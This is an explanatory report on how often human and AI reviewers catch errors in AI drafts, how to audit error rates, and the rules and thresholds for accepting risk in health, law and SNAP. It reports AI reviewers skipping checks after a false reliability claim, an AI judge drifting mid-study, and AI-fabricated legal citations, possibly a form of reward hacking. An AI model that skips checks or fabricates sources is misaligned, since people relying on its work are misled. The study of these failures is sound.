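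These percentages for blood cells can't be applied directly to letters or code. But if people reviewing AI drafts also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, a better AI system will reduce the errors that get through by less than its makers expect. Suppose people review 1,000 drafts and the share with an error falls from 10% to 2%. If reviewers still caught 70% of the errors, the number they missed would fall from 30 to six. If they caught only 50% of the rarer errors, they would miss ten. In the physicians' simulation, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Doctors could miss an even larger share where serious errors are much rarer.

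The evidence on time pressure is less direct. Zhou and colleagues note that clinicians are pressed to spend less time on documentation and often review notes only superficially, but their study did not vary the time available. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that pace, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes. Clinicians given less time may check less, but these simulations do not show how many more errors they would miss.

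An experiment by Lijo did limit the reviewer's effort, though the reviewer was an AI model. The model checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings and could look up only a set number of them. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A person in a hurry might choose better or worse figures to look up, but they also couldn't check a figure against a source they had no time to open.

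Reviewers may miss more errors when the writing is fluent, because a confident, well-organized draft can seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. A good test would give reviewers the same error in polished and in clumsy prose.

Some evidence suggests that the way an AI's work is presented can change reviewers' confidence without changing their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants using the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps, missed small errors that had large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

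### Errors that leave nothing to see

A reviewer reading a draft clinical note can question a wrong dose, but has nothing on the page to question when an allergy is missing. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, argues that a lawyer can check a citation against a legal database but can find a missing precedent only by repeating the research. That may be true of open-ended research, but the reviewer of a clinical note can at least compare it with a transcript of the visit, if one exists and there is time to read it.

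People do not always find omissions harder to catch than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Those omissions were failures to recognize an emergency. A physician could notice them by reading the patient's message, which is a different task from noticing that a note has left out something a patient said an hour ago.

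Fox and colleagues also cite a test by Shen and colleagues in which 12 radiologists found an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. A careful reader could detect these omissions from the report alone. In another study they cite, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the omissions in medical summaries. Fox and colleagues consider even 50.4% an optimistic upper limit.

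The second study, *CARE* (2026), also tested software that highlights possible omissions for the reviewer. The highlights covered 56.7% of the true omissions and the clinicians found another 22.3%, totaling 79%. That total counts a highlighted omission as found even if the clinician ignored it, and clinicians independently marked only about half of the highlighted passages. The test involved only three clinicians, so the results are at most promising.

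AI reviewers have particular trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI evaluation, gave AI models pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The models had to score the faulty note lower, which they would do half the time by guessing. Across eight ways of setting up the task, they succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

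Results improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 36.9% of the faulty notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. A more cautious version detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, but the study did not count false alarms. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions.

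### What an AI reviewer does with a false reputation

Lijo's main experiment tested the previous section's theory of over-trust by telling a reviewer, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5, that errors were ten times rarer than they were. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. The model reviewed the briefs, each of which contained nine figures. Lijo instructed it to treat each lookup as a loss of three minutes and each missed error as a loss of ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the drafts were faulty.

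Of 40 drafts, 12 contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When the instructions falsely gave a rate of 3%, the same reviewer checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. As a result, it caught only three of the 12 errors (25%) and left a wrong figure in nine of the 40 drafts (22.5%).

The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, and missed errors only when it did not look. Skipping the check was a reasonable response to bad information, since a full check is not worth doing if only 3% of drafts are faulty. Warning the reviewer to treat the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and it still missed seven errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

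In a separate test, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. At 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and at 10% or more it checked everything. It rarely chose anything in between. These results all come from one model with exact costs in its instructions, so they aren't direct evidence about people. But if an organization uses such a model as its checker, a sentence in the instructions about how reliable the drafts are could stop most of the checking.

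### What detection rate can a planner assume?

The table gathers the human results. They come from different tasks, so their order is not a ranking of the professions.

| Who checked what | Share of errors found | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians editing AI-drafted messages | About 33% | PcMED Project |
| Doctors signing notes that a transcriptionist had corrected | 49% of the remaining significant errors | Zhou and colleagues |
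| Students looking for cancerous cells, when 10% were cancerous | 49% | Epping and colleagues |
| Clinicians looking for omissions with the source beside them | 50% | Fox and colleagues |
| Radiologists looking for missing words | 62% on average; 42% to 92% individually | Fox and colleagues |
| Transcriptionists correcting speech-recognition text | 91% of significant errors | Zhou and colleagues |

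It is reasonable to start by assuming that a busy professional who reads AI drafts alongside other work will catch a third to a half of serious errors. The 70% catch rate in the worked example would be optimistic for this reviewer. At that rate 22 errors escaped, but 30 would escape at 50% and about 37 at one-third. An organization that cannot accept 37 escaped errors should not rely on this kind of review until it has measured how many errors its own reviewers catch. A planner could justify assuming 90% only if trained checkers have the original material and enough time, and the errors are visible in the text.

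Using a range of rates also shows whether the decision depends on the assumption. In the simulation of food-aid reviews, Chohlas-Wood assumes that caseworkers correct 80% of the real errors that AI flags, then repeats the calculation with 60% and 100%. Those rates would be too high for a caseworker who has to find the mistakes in a finished draft unaided, because they apply to errors the software has already pointed out.

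A policy of human review could describe any row of the table. To estimate a detection rate, a planner needs to know who the reviewer is, what they compare the draft with, how long they have, which errors matter and how often those errors occur. If two organizations had a person review every draft and the drafts were equally faulty, the one with the table's lowest detection rate would let through more than seven times as many errors as the one with the highest.

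## How does an organization find out how often its AI is wrong?

The calculations so far treat the draft error rate as known, but an organization has to estimate it. It can test the AI before using it, audit a sample of live work, or collect reports of incidents, meaning errors that someone noticed after the work was in use. Tests are quick, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Audits measure errors in the organization's own work, but they take a lot of staff time. Incident reports take little effort to collect and can reveal errors nobody thought to test for, but they do not give an error rate on their own.

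### Tests before deployment

A buyer often sees a new tool handle one document without errors and look ready for use. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja compared this kind of demonstration with a stricter test. Ahuja tested four AI models, each set up in three ways, on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as copying fixed details out of fund documents and checking whether a closing balance matched a list of transactions. Ahuja ran each of the 72 configurations three times.

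A configuration passed the demonstration if it got everything right in one run on one case. To meet the production standard, it had to get at least 99% of its answers right across all cases and runs, and always give the same output for the same input. At least 95% of any passages it cited had to exist, and any confidence levels it stated had to separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well. Of the 72 configurations, 57 passed the demonstration and only 32 met the production standard. Most of the 25 that passed only the demonstration were not accurate enough, but three failed the production standard only because their output changed from run to run.

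An average across tasks can also hide a serious weakness. One model was right 92.7% of the time overall but only 31.9% of the time when reconciling balances. It did about as well as a coin toss at deciding whether a balance matched, and much worse at giving the size of the discrepancy. A buyer who tested it with one yes-or-no question could easily have gotten a correct answer.

Ahuja also measured how much of the output a person would have to check to leave no more than 1% of answers wrong. That share fell from 100% to 49%, the figure mentioned earlier, when the tool cited sources and stated its confidence. Ahuja set the confidence cut-off using half of the cases and applied it to the other half, much as a firm would move from a pilot to live work. The remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations, but in the other three, a firm relying on its pilot would have exceeded its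 limit.

These standards are one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, and different standards would pass a different number of tools. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the tools would probably make more errors in practice. Ahuja's answer key also contained a mistake that marked two models wrong for a correct answer and a third right for an incorrect one. Ahuja found it only because the result looked implausible. An organization that writes its own test should have someone recheck the key wherever several models disagree with it.

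### The standard changes the count

The error rate for the Davis drafts depended on which errors counted, and a reviewer's instructions can affect the rate in a similar way. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, most of them in August 2026. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the scribe's note included a physical examination describing the rash.

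AI models searched the 565 notes and found 5,898 possible errors that seemed important enough to consider. A panel of AI models then tried to refute them. The panel upheld 618, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one upheld error.

Fox and colleagues then had one model judge the same possible errors in 115 of the notes under two instructions. When told to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so, the model flagged 27.8% of the notes. It flagged 96.5% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. Another company's model flagged 54.8% under the stricter instruction.

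The 28% figure counts errors that are hard to dispute, while the 97% figure is closer to how often a careful reader would want to change something, so neither is the true error rate. Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions and upheld almost all of the errors it had accepted. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests that their standard was closer to the broad one behind the 97% figure.

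The standard also affected comparisons between products. Under the strict instruction, the model upheld a share of possible errors that was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the broad one, it was only 1.2 times as high, and the two worst scribes switched ranks. Two vendors' error rates may therefore differ because the vendors used different standards. A buyer can usefully compare the rates only if the same reviewers apply the same written standard to both products.

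### How many clean drafts are enough?

An organization can audit a random sample of live work, checking it carefully enough to find nearly all the errors. Auditing drafts before review measures the draft error rate, and auditing finished work measures the error rate that remains after review. In the worked example of 1,000 drafts, the audits would find error rates of about 5% and 2.2%. The difference shows how many errors review stops, without relying on what reviewers choose to log.

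Suppose an organization wants to stop checking once the draft error rate is below break-even. It audits n random drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate is q, each draft has a 1 − q chance of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − q)^n. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below q, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 20 ÷ −ln(1 − q)

Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small, this gives a simple rule:

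clean drafts needed ≈ 3 ÷ target error rate

Lijo applies the rule to the break-even rate of about 0.85% from the earlier example and gets 352 drafts, all of which must be checked and found free of errors. The table gives the exact numbers for other targets. The last column assumes 15 minutes of checking per draft, enough to find 95% of errors on Lijo's detection curve.

| Target error rate | Clean drafts needed | Hours of auditing |
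|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 15 |
| 2% | 149 | 37 |
| 1% | 299 | 75 |
| 0.85% | 352 | 88 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 |

*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) applies the same reasoning to French court decisions. An AI model sorted passages by whether they implicitly applied an article of the Civil Code, and legal experts checked 100 of the passages it rejected. They found no mistakes, so probably fewer than about 3% of the model's rejections were wrong. The true rate could still be 2%, or 200 mistakes in 10,000 rejected passages.

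A good tool can easily fail this test. An AI system with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the break-even rate, would have only about a one-in-four chance of producing 352 drafts in a row without an error. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.3%, so the organization could no longer be confident that the rate was below break-even. It could plan from the start for a sample that allows one error, but it would then need about 560 drafts.

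Auditors miss errors too. If they find only 70% of errors, the organization needs 504 drafts in which they find none, and if they find half, it needs 706. Asking busy staff to audit drafts the way they normally review them would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

### When an audit goes out of date

The formula works only if future drafts have the same chance of error as the drafts in the sample. A model update can suddenly change that chance. The 352 clean drafts came from the old version, so they are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike, and finding that out requires testing. Customers may not know that an update has happened. Fox and colleagues had no version number for any of the three scribes, so they could only date their results.

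Frequent model updates can make a strict error target impossible to confirm. An organization that audits 30 drafts a week needs almost 12 weeks to audit 352 drafts. If the vendor updates the model every four weeks, the organization can audit at most 120 drafts from any one version. Even if none of them contains an error, the organization can conclude only that the error rate is below about 2.5%.

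A change of task has a similar effect, and Lijo limits the conclusion to the kind of task audited. Suppose the 352 drafts were 300 routine letters and 52 replies to complaints. The audit would support an error rate below about 1% for the routine letters, but only below 5.6% for the replies. If the organization then used the AI mainly for complaints, the combined figure would be misleading.

The error rate can also change when the model and the task stay the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens in medicine. The mix of patients may change, or the relationship between patients' characteristics and the condition the software predicts may. For example, a clinic that takes on many older patients with long medication lists might see more wrong doses in its AI-written drafts.

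If the auditor is an AI model, its judgments may also shift. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether citations were real. Partway through the study, the judge began relying less on evidence and calling more citations fabricated. The researchers noticed and had a sample judged again, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect on their comparisons.

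An organization can keep a set of drafts with known errors and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the drafts stay the same, a change in the scores would point to a change in the judge. The organization can also run a saved set of typical inputs through each new version of the drafting model. This will catch some problems quickly, but the organization still needs to audit live work again, because the saved inputs may no longer resemble it.

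### What incident records collect

An escaped error becomes an incident report only if someone notices it and then reports it. As a rough formula:

reported errors = outputs used × escaped error rate × share noticed × share reported

In the worked example, 22 errors get past the reviewers. If people notice half of them and report half of those they notice, the organization will record five or six. The recorded number could fall because the AI improved, because reviewers caught more errors, or because people stopped reporting them.

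The AI Incident Database is a public collection of alleged harms and near harms involving AI. It relies mainly on news coverage and combines several reports of the same event into one entry. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, including 19 about errors in legal filings, policy documents, journalism and other formal records. Many of the new entries were incidents from Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to search local coverage there and work backwards. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

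News coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that more incidents reach the database when AI attracts more attention, but that individual failures become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. In the paper's view, under-reporting is the larger effect. People also seldom report safeguards that worked, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents. Such a catalogue can therefore show how a safeguard failed, but not how often it fails.

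Medical devices have a more formal reporting system. US law requires manufacturers to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for 823 AI devices, and more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. Those devices might be the worst, or the most widely used, or their makers might be unusually careful about reporting. Researchers cannot tell which from the database because it does not record how often people use each device. All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date.

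A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found no reports or notices for 826 of them, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices were in that group. Devices with a report or notice were still much more likely to have been recalled (27%, compared with 2.7% of those without).

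An organization's own incident log can be much more useful than a public database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that companies that build or use AI can collect far more detail about their own systems, though outsiders usually cannot see it. A company also knows how much work its AI produced, so it can calculate reported errors per 1,000 letters or incidents per code change. The log still depends on people noticing and reporting errors, so a rise in reports just after staff learn how to file them may reflect better reporting rather than more errors.

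### What a falling count can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where someone submitted false material generated by AI, usually citations to cases that do not exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. There were 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

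The data show that fabricated citations still reach courts in dozens of countries, despite years of publicity. The recorded number fell by 19% between the first and third quarters, but this does not establish that AI-assisted filings became more accurate, because nobody knows how many there were. If people filed twice as many in the third quarter as in the first, the recorded rate per filing fell by 59%, but if they filed 30% fewer, it rose by 16%.

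Part of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But in late December 2025 the database held only 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has since added more than 230 older cases, an increase of about a third. The third-quarter count would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's current count. The fourth-quarter count is even less reliable because the quarter is unfinished.

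The database is also a poor guide to how well law firms check their work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of its cases involve people representing themselves. A filing is counted only if a judge or an opponent notices the problem and a judge then writes about it. They can easily prove that a cited case doesn't exist, but they may not comment on a real case that supports the argument badly. If AI now invents fewer cases but makes subtle mistakes more often, the count could fall without filings becoming more reliable.

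A British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), grew from 76 entries to 100 in the eight weeks to late October 2026. It includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, so its total is not directly comparable with Charlotin's. Lee also warns that the figures do not show how error rates differ between lawyers and other people.

To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an organization also needs to measure how much people use the AI. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses the number of miles driven autonomously in California. It also estimates how many recent incidents have yet to appear in the records. No court publishes an equivalent count of AI-assisted filings.

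AI errors are easier to count in scientific papers, because researchers can check all the references instead of waiting for someone to complain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some titles could not be found even before AI chatbots existed, often because of formatting problems or gaps in the indexes, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on the preprint site arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a site for social science and law.

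These figures are estimates of errors that escaped checking, not of how often AI invents a reference. Authors may have removed some false references before submitting their papers, and they wrote many references without AI. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the false references got past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check references.

### Comparing AI-assisted work with human work

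Zhao and colleagues could separate new errors from old ones because they had papers from before the spread of AI. Many organizations have no such baseline. The scribe census, for example, included no notes written by people, so it cannot show whether a clinic would have fewer faulty notes without a scribe.

Two studies that Fox and colleagues cite did include human notes, and the human notes did better in both. In a study by an AI scribe vendor, raters found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. The other study compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard consultations. Raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human notes higher on every measure.

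To make a fair comparison, an organization can assign tasks at random to staff working with the AI and staff working without it. This prevents staff from giving the AI only the easy cases. Both groups finish the work as usual, including any review, because comparing raw AI drafts with finished human work would leave out the corrections that reviewers make. In Lijo's design, an independent auditor then checks the finished work without knowing which group produced it, since an auditor who knew that a document came from AI might search it harder for mistakes.

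The auditor may be able to tell which documents involved AI by their writing style. Putting all the documents into the same template would help hide this. The auditor should also have the same kind of source material for documents with and without AI involvement, such as a recording of the patient's visit. Otherwise omissions may be easier to find in one group than in the other.

Comparing error rates with and without AI requires many documents when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of finished documents contain an error without AI and 4% do with it. An organization would need to audit about 1,140 documents from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 from each, it would expect to find one faulty document in one group and two in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

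An organization that no longer does the work without AI can mix documents from before it adopted AI into the audit. These are weaker evidence of the human error rate, because the staff and the cases may have changed, and the auditor may have no recording to compare with an old note. Measuring the human error rate before adopting AI is much easier.

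## What rules and procedures set the limit?

An organization that has estimated its error rate still has to decide whether the rate is low enough. Formal procedures end in risk acceptance, a recorded decision by someone with authority that the remaining risk is tolerable. Most of these procedures specify who decides and in what order but leave the acceptable level to the organization, although a few laws set a numerical limit.

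### Scoring a medication list

Makers of medical devices manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The standard does not specify an acceptable level of risk, so the maker first writes down how much it will accept. It then lists the ways the product could cause harm, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and compares the results with its criteria. Where a risk is too high, the maker adds safeguards and estimates what remains. If that is still too high and no further safeguard is practicable, the maker may go ahead only if the medical benefit outweighs the risk. After launch, the maker collects reports from users and revises its estimates.

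In England, the NHS applies a similar process to health software. The DCB0129 standard covers the company that makes the software, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or practice that uses it. Each organization must keep a hazard log of what could go wrong and what it has done about it. Each must also appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who approves the written case that the software is safe enough.

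Many organizations rate risks with a matrix. The ratings below follow the example grid in NHS guidance. "Minor" means brief or negligible harm to one patient, "major" includes one death or permanent disability, and "catastrophic" means several deaths or permanent disabilities.

| Likelihood of harm | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
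| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A risk rated 1 needs no further action. A risk rated 2 is acceptable if reducing it further would cost more than it is worth, and a 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical. The organization must reduce a risk rated 4, and a 5 is unacceptable.

A hospital that uses AI to draft each patient's list of take-home medicines might fill in the matrix as follows. The ratings are illustrative.

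| Error in the draft | Possible harm | First rating | Safeguard | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner missing | Stroke | Major, high: 4 | Software compares the list with pharmacy records, and a clinician resolves each difference | Major, low: 3 |
| Weekly methotrexate listed as daily | Fatal overdose | Major, medium: 3 | Software blocks daily methotrexate until a pharmacist confirms it | Major, very low: 2 |
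| Stopped blood-pressure drug still listed | Fainting and a broken hip | Considerable, medium: 3 | Same comparison with pharmacy records | Considerable, low: 2 |
| Drug name misspelled but recognizable | Brief confusion | Minor, high: 2 | None | Minor, high: 2 |

ISO 14971 ranks designing the hazard out of the product as the best safeguard, followed by protective measures such as the methotrexate block, and then information for the user. A notice telling clinicians to check the draft carefully counts as information for the user, the lowest-ranked safeguard.

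The risk from the missing blood thinner is still rated 3 after the comparison with pharmacy records. The hospital can start using the system only if someone concludes that reducing the risk further is impractical, records the reason and signs. By signing, that person accepts a certain number of errors, although the form may not state an error rate.

The same "low" likelihood can mean very different numbers of harmed patients. Suppose the AI leaves the blood thinner out of 2% of the lists that should include one, reviewers miss half of these omissions, and one missed omission in 50 harms the patient. One list in 5,000 then leads to harm, which a hospital might well call low. But a hospital group that produces 20,000 such lists a year should expect four harmed patients, and with 60,000 lists it should expect 12, even though the risk per list, and so the rating, is the same. Anyone using a matrix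 should write down whether likelihood means per list or per year, and should review the rating when volume grows.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A matrix does not show the hospital when to stop adding safeguards, but British safety law has a test for this. The test dates from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death. An employer must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The employer lists the possible safeguards and adopts those that are already good practice. It then adopts each remaining safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

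ALARP is stricter than the break-even rule, under which a check is worth making only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. If one patient is harmed per 5,000 lists, a pharmacist's check that costs £3 per list and prevents four-fifths of the harm would cost the hospital £18,750 per harm prevented. A second check at the same price that prevents half of the remaining harm would cost £150,000 per harm prevented. If the hospital values avoiding one such harm at £100,000, the break-even rule supports the first check and rejects the second. Under ALARP, the hospital would have to make both checks if "grossly disproportionate" meant a cost of more than three times the benefit.

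The multiple of three is an assumption, because the law does not specify one. EU law on medical devices goes further by requiring makers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Both tests favor more checking than the break-even rule does, but someone still has to judge how much more.

### When the organization chooses its own tolerance

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute, does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate. It defines risk tolerance as an organization's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. Under the framework, managers set and document their own tolerance. Staff describe the system's intended use and the people it could affect, measure its performance, and compare the remaining risk with the tolerance. Managers then decide whether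 to go ahead, and document the remaining risk for buyers and users. The main limit on their discretion is that an organization should stop developing or using a system when severe harm is occurring or imminent, until it can manage the risk.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives similar advice in *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*. The guidance notes that a higher accuracy target could make a system respond more slowly. It recommends that customers reconsider their thresholds when such conflicts arise and record the final numbers and the reasons for them.

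Two hospitals could follow this advice with the same AI tool, and one could still accept ten times as many errors as the other. The written record is still useful. If a manager chose a 2% limit because it sounded reasonable, an auditor can find that out and ask for a better reason.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act, a binding law, requires high-risk systems to achieve "appropriate" accuracy but does not specify a level. It also requires them to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A program that only drafts routine letters will often fall outside both groups, and so outside the accuracy requirement.

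Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that the European Commission has described accuracy in this context as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, which is not the same as its share of correct answers. They identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough, and each involves a value judgment.

The developer first chooses which errors to measure and how heavily to weigh them, such as missed melanomas against false alarms. The developer must also decide whether to combine several measures into one score. A combined score is easier to compare with a threshold, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see which errors the developer cared about. Next, the developer chooses the test data. The data might include the right proportions of women and of Black patients but still have too few Black women for the developer to notice that the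 software works badly for them. Finally, the developer chooses the threshold.

The accuracy required of a system depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that if a hospital replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients with software, the software should outperform the dermatologists. A lower level of accuracy might be enough if general practitioners use the same software as an extra check on patients who would not otherwise see a specialist.

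The Act requires developers to list the measures they use, justify them and report expected accuracy, including for relevant groups of people. In most cases, though, the developer assesses its own compliance. Technical standards will give more detail, and a developer that follows an official harmonized standard is legally presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to explain how to choose and document measures, but not to set an acceptable level.

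As of December 2026, no developer has to meet the accuracy requirement. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed it. The requirement will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. By October they had published one harmonized standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

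Some systems have more time to meet the requirement or may be exempt from it. According to the law firm Cooley's summary of the amendment, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, high-risk systems for public authorities have until August 2030. In the original Act, that date appeared in a provision about systems already on the market, so it may not apply to new systems. Companies can also keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, without new obligations, as long as its design doesn't materially change.

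### A number with money attached

In SNAP, the US food assistance program, Congress has tied each state's share of benefit costs to its payment error rate. The first two columns below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of* (2026). The third applies them to a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Annual bill |
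|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

For the first year, fiscal 2028, a state can use its 2025 or 2026 error rate, whichever is lower. After that, each year's bill depends on the error rate three years earlier, so a state that adopts an error-prone AI tool might not pay for the tool's mistakes until years later. States with error rates at or above 6% must also send the federal government a plan for correcting the causes of their errors, according to USDA.

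The schedule makes an exception for states with high error rates. A state with a rate of 13.33% or more in fiscal 2025 gets an extra year before it has to pay, and a rate that high in 2026 delays payment until fiscal 2030. A state at 13.4% could therefore owe nothing in the first year while a state at 13.2% owes 15%.

On 6 December 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone cost-sharing for all states until fiscal 2030, as Higham (2026) reports in *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*. Congress has not passed it. Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026) reports that many states use decades-old computer systems. Some want to try AI tools that catch errors, but they would need time to install them, train staff and get federal permission.

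### Could AI review get states below 6%?

In a simulation from November 2026, Chohlas-Wood compared three ways of checking SNAP cases before states pay the benefits. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search chosen parts of the riskiest ones, such as income or housing costs. In the second, AI reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. In the third, which combines the first two, staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

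The simulation used federal audit data from 48 states and the District of Columbia, 27 of which started at or above 6%.

| Method | Assumed time per check | Assumed chance of correcting an error that is present | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | 10 minutes per part of a case | 50% | 25 |
| AI flags | 5 minutes per flag | 80% | 19 |
| Combined | As above for each type of check | As above for each type of check | 26 |

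Chohlas-Wood also assumed that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file, and that one flag in five is false. Staff would then spend 500 minutes on 100 flags and correct 64 real errors, or just under eight minutes per correction. Finding an error without a flag takes much longer because most of the places staff look contain none. If one search in five covers a part of the case with an error, staff spend an average of 100 minutes per successful search. This difference largely explains why the risk-based method cost about seven times as much as the combined one in the median jurisdiction where both reached the target.

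In some states, AI flags alone cannot bring the error rate below 6%, because AI cannot find income that an applicant never reported. In California, the flags brought the rate below 6% with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed. In Massachusetts, the rate was still above 6% after AI had found every error it could detect.

The simulation did not run an actual AI system, so the AI's accuracy is an assumption. When Chohlas-Wood changed which kinds of error AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target ranged from 14 to 27 with AI flags alone, but only from 25 to 27 with the combined method. The starting error rates came from public data that leave out ineligible households, and they are generally a few percentage points lower than the official rates. The simulation also used hindsight to choose the best parts of each case to search. States would probably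 find the target harder to reach in practice than in the simulation. The finding that AI flags make review cheaper is more secure, since the combined method cost less than risk scores alone in most jurisdictions in every variation tested.

A state with a true error rate just below 6% could still get an official rate of 6% or more, because the official rate is estimated from a sample of cases. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, put the average standard error of that estimate at about 1.1 percentage points. With that standard error, a state with a true rate of 5.5% would have about a one-in-three chance of an official rate of 6% or more. To be 95% sure of staying below 6%, a state would need a true rate of about 4.2%.

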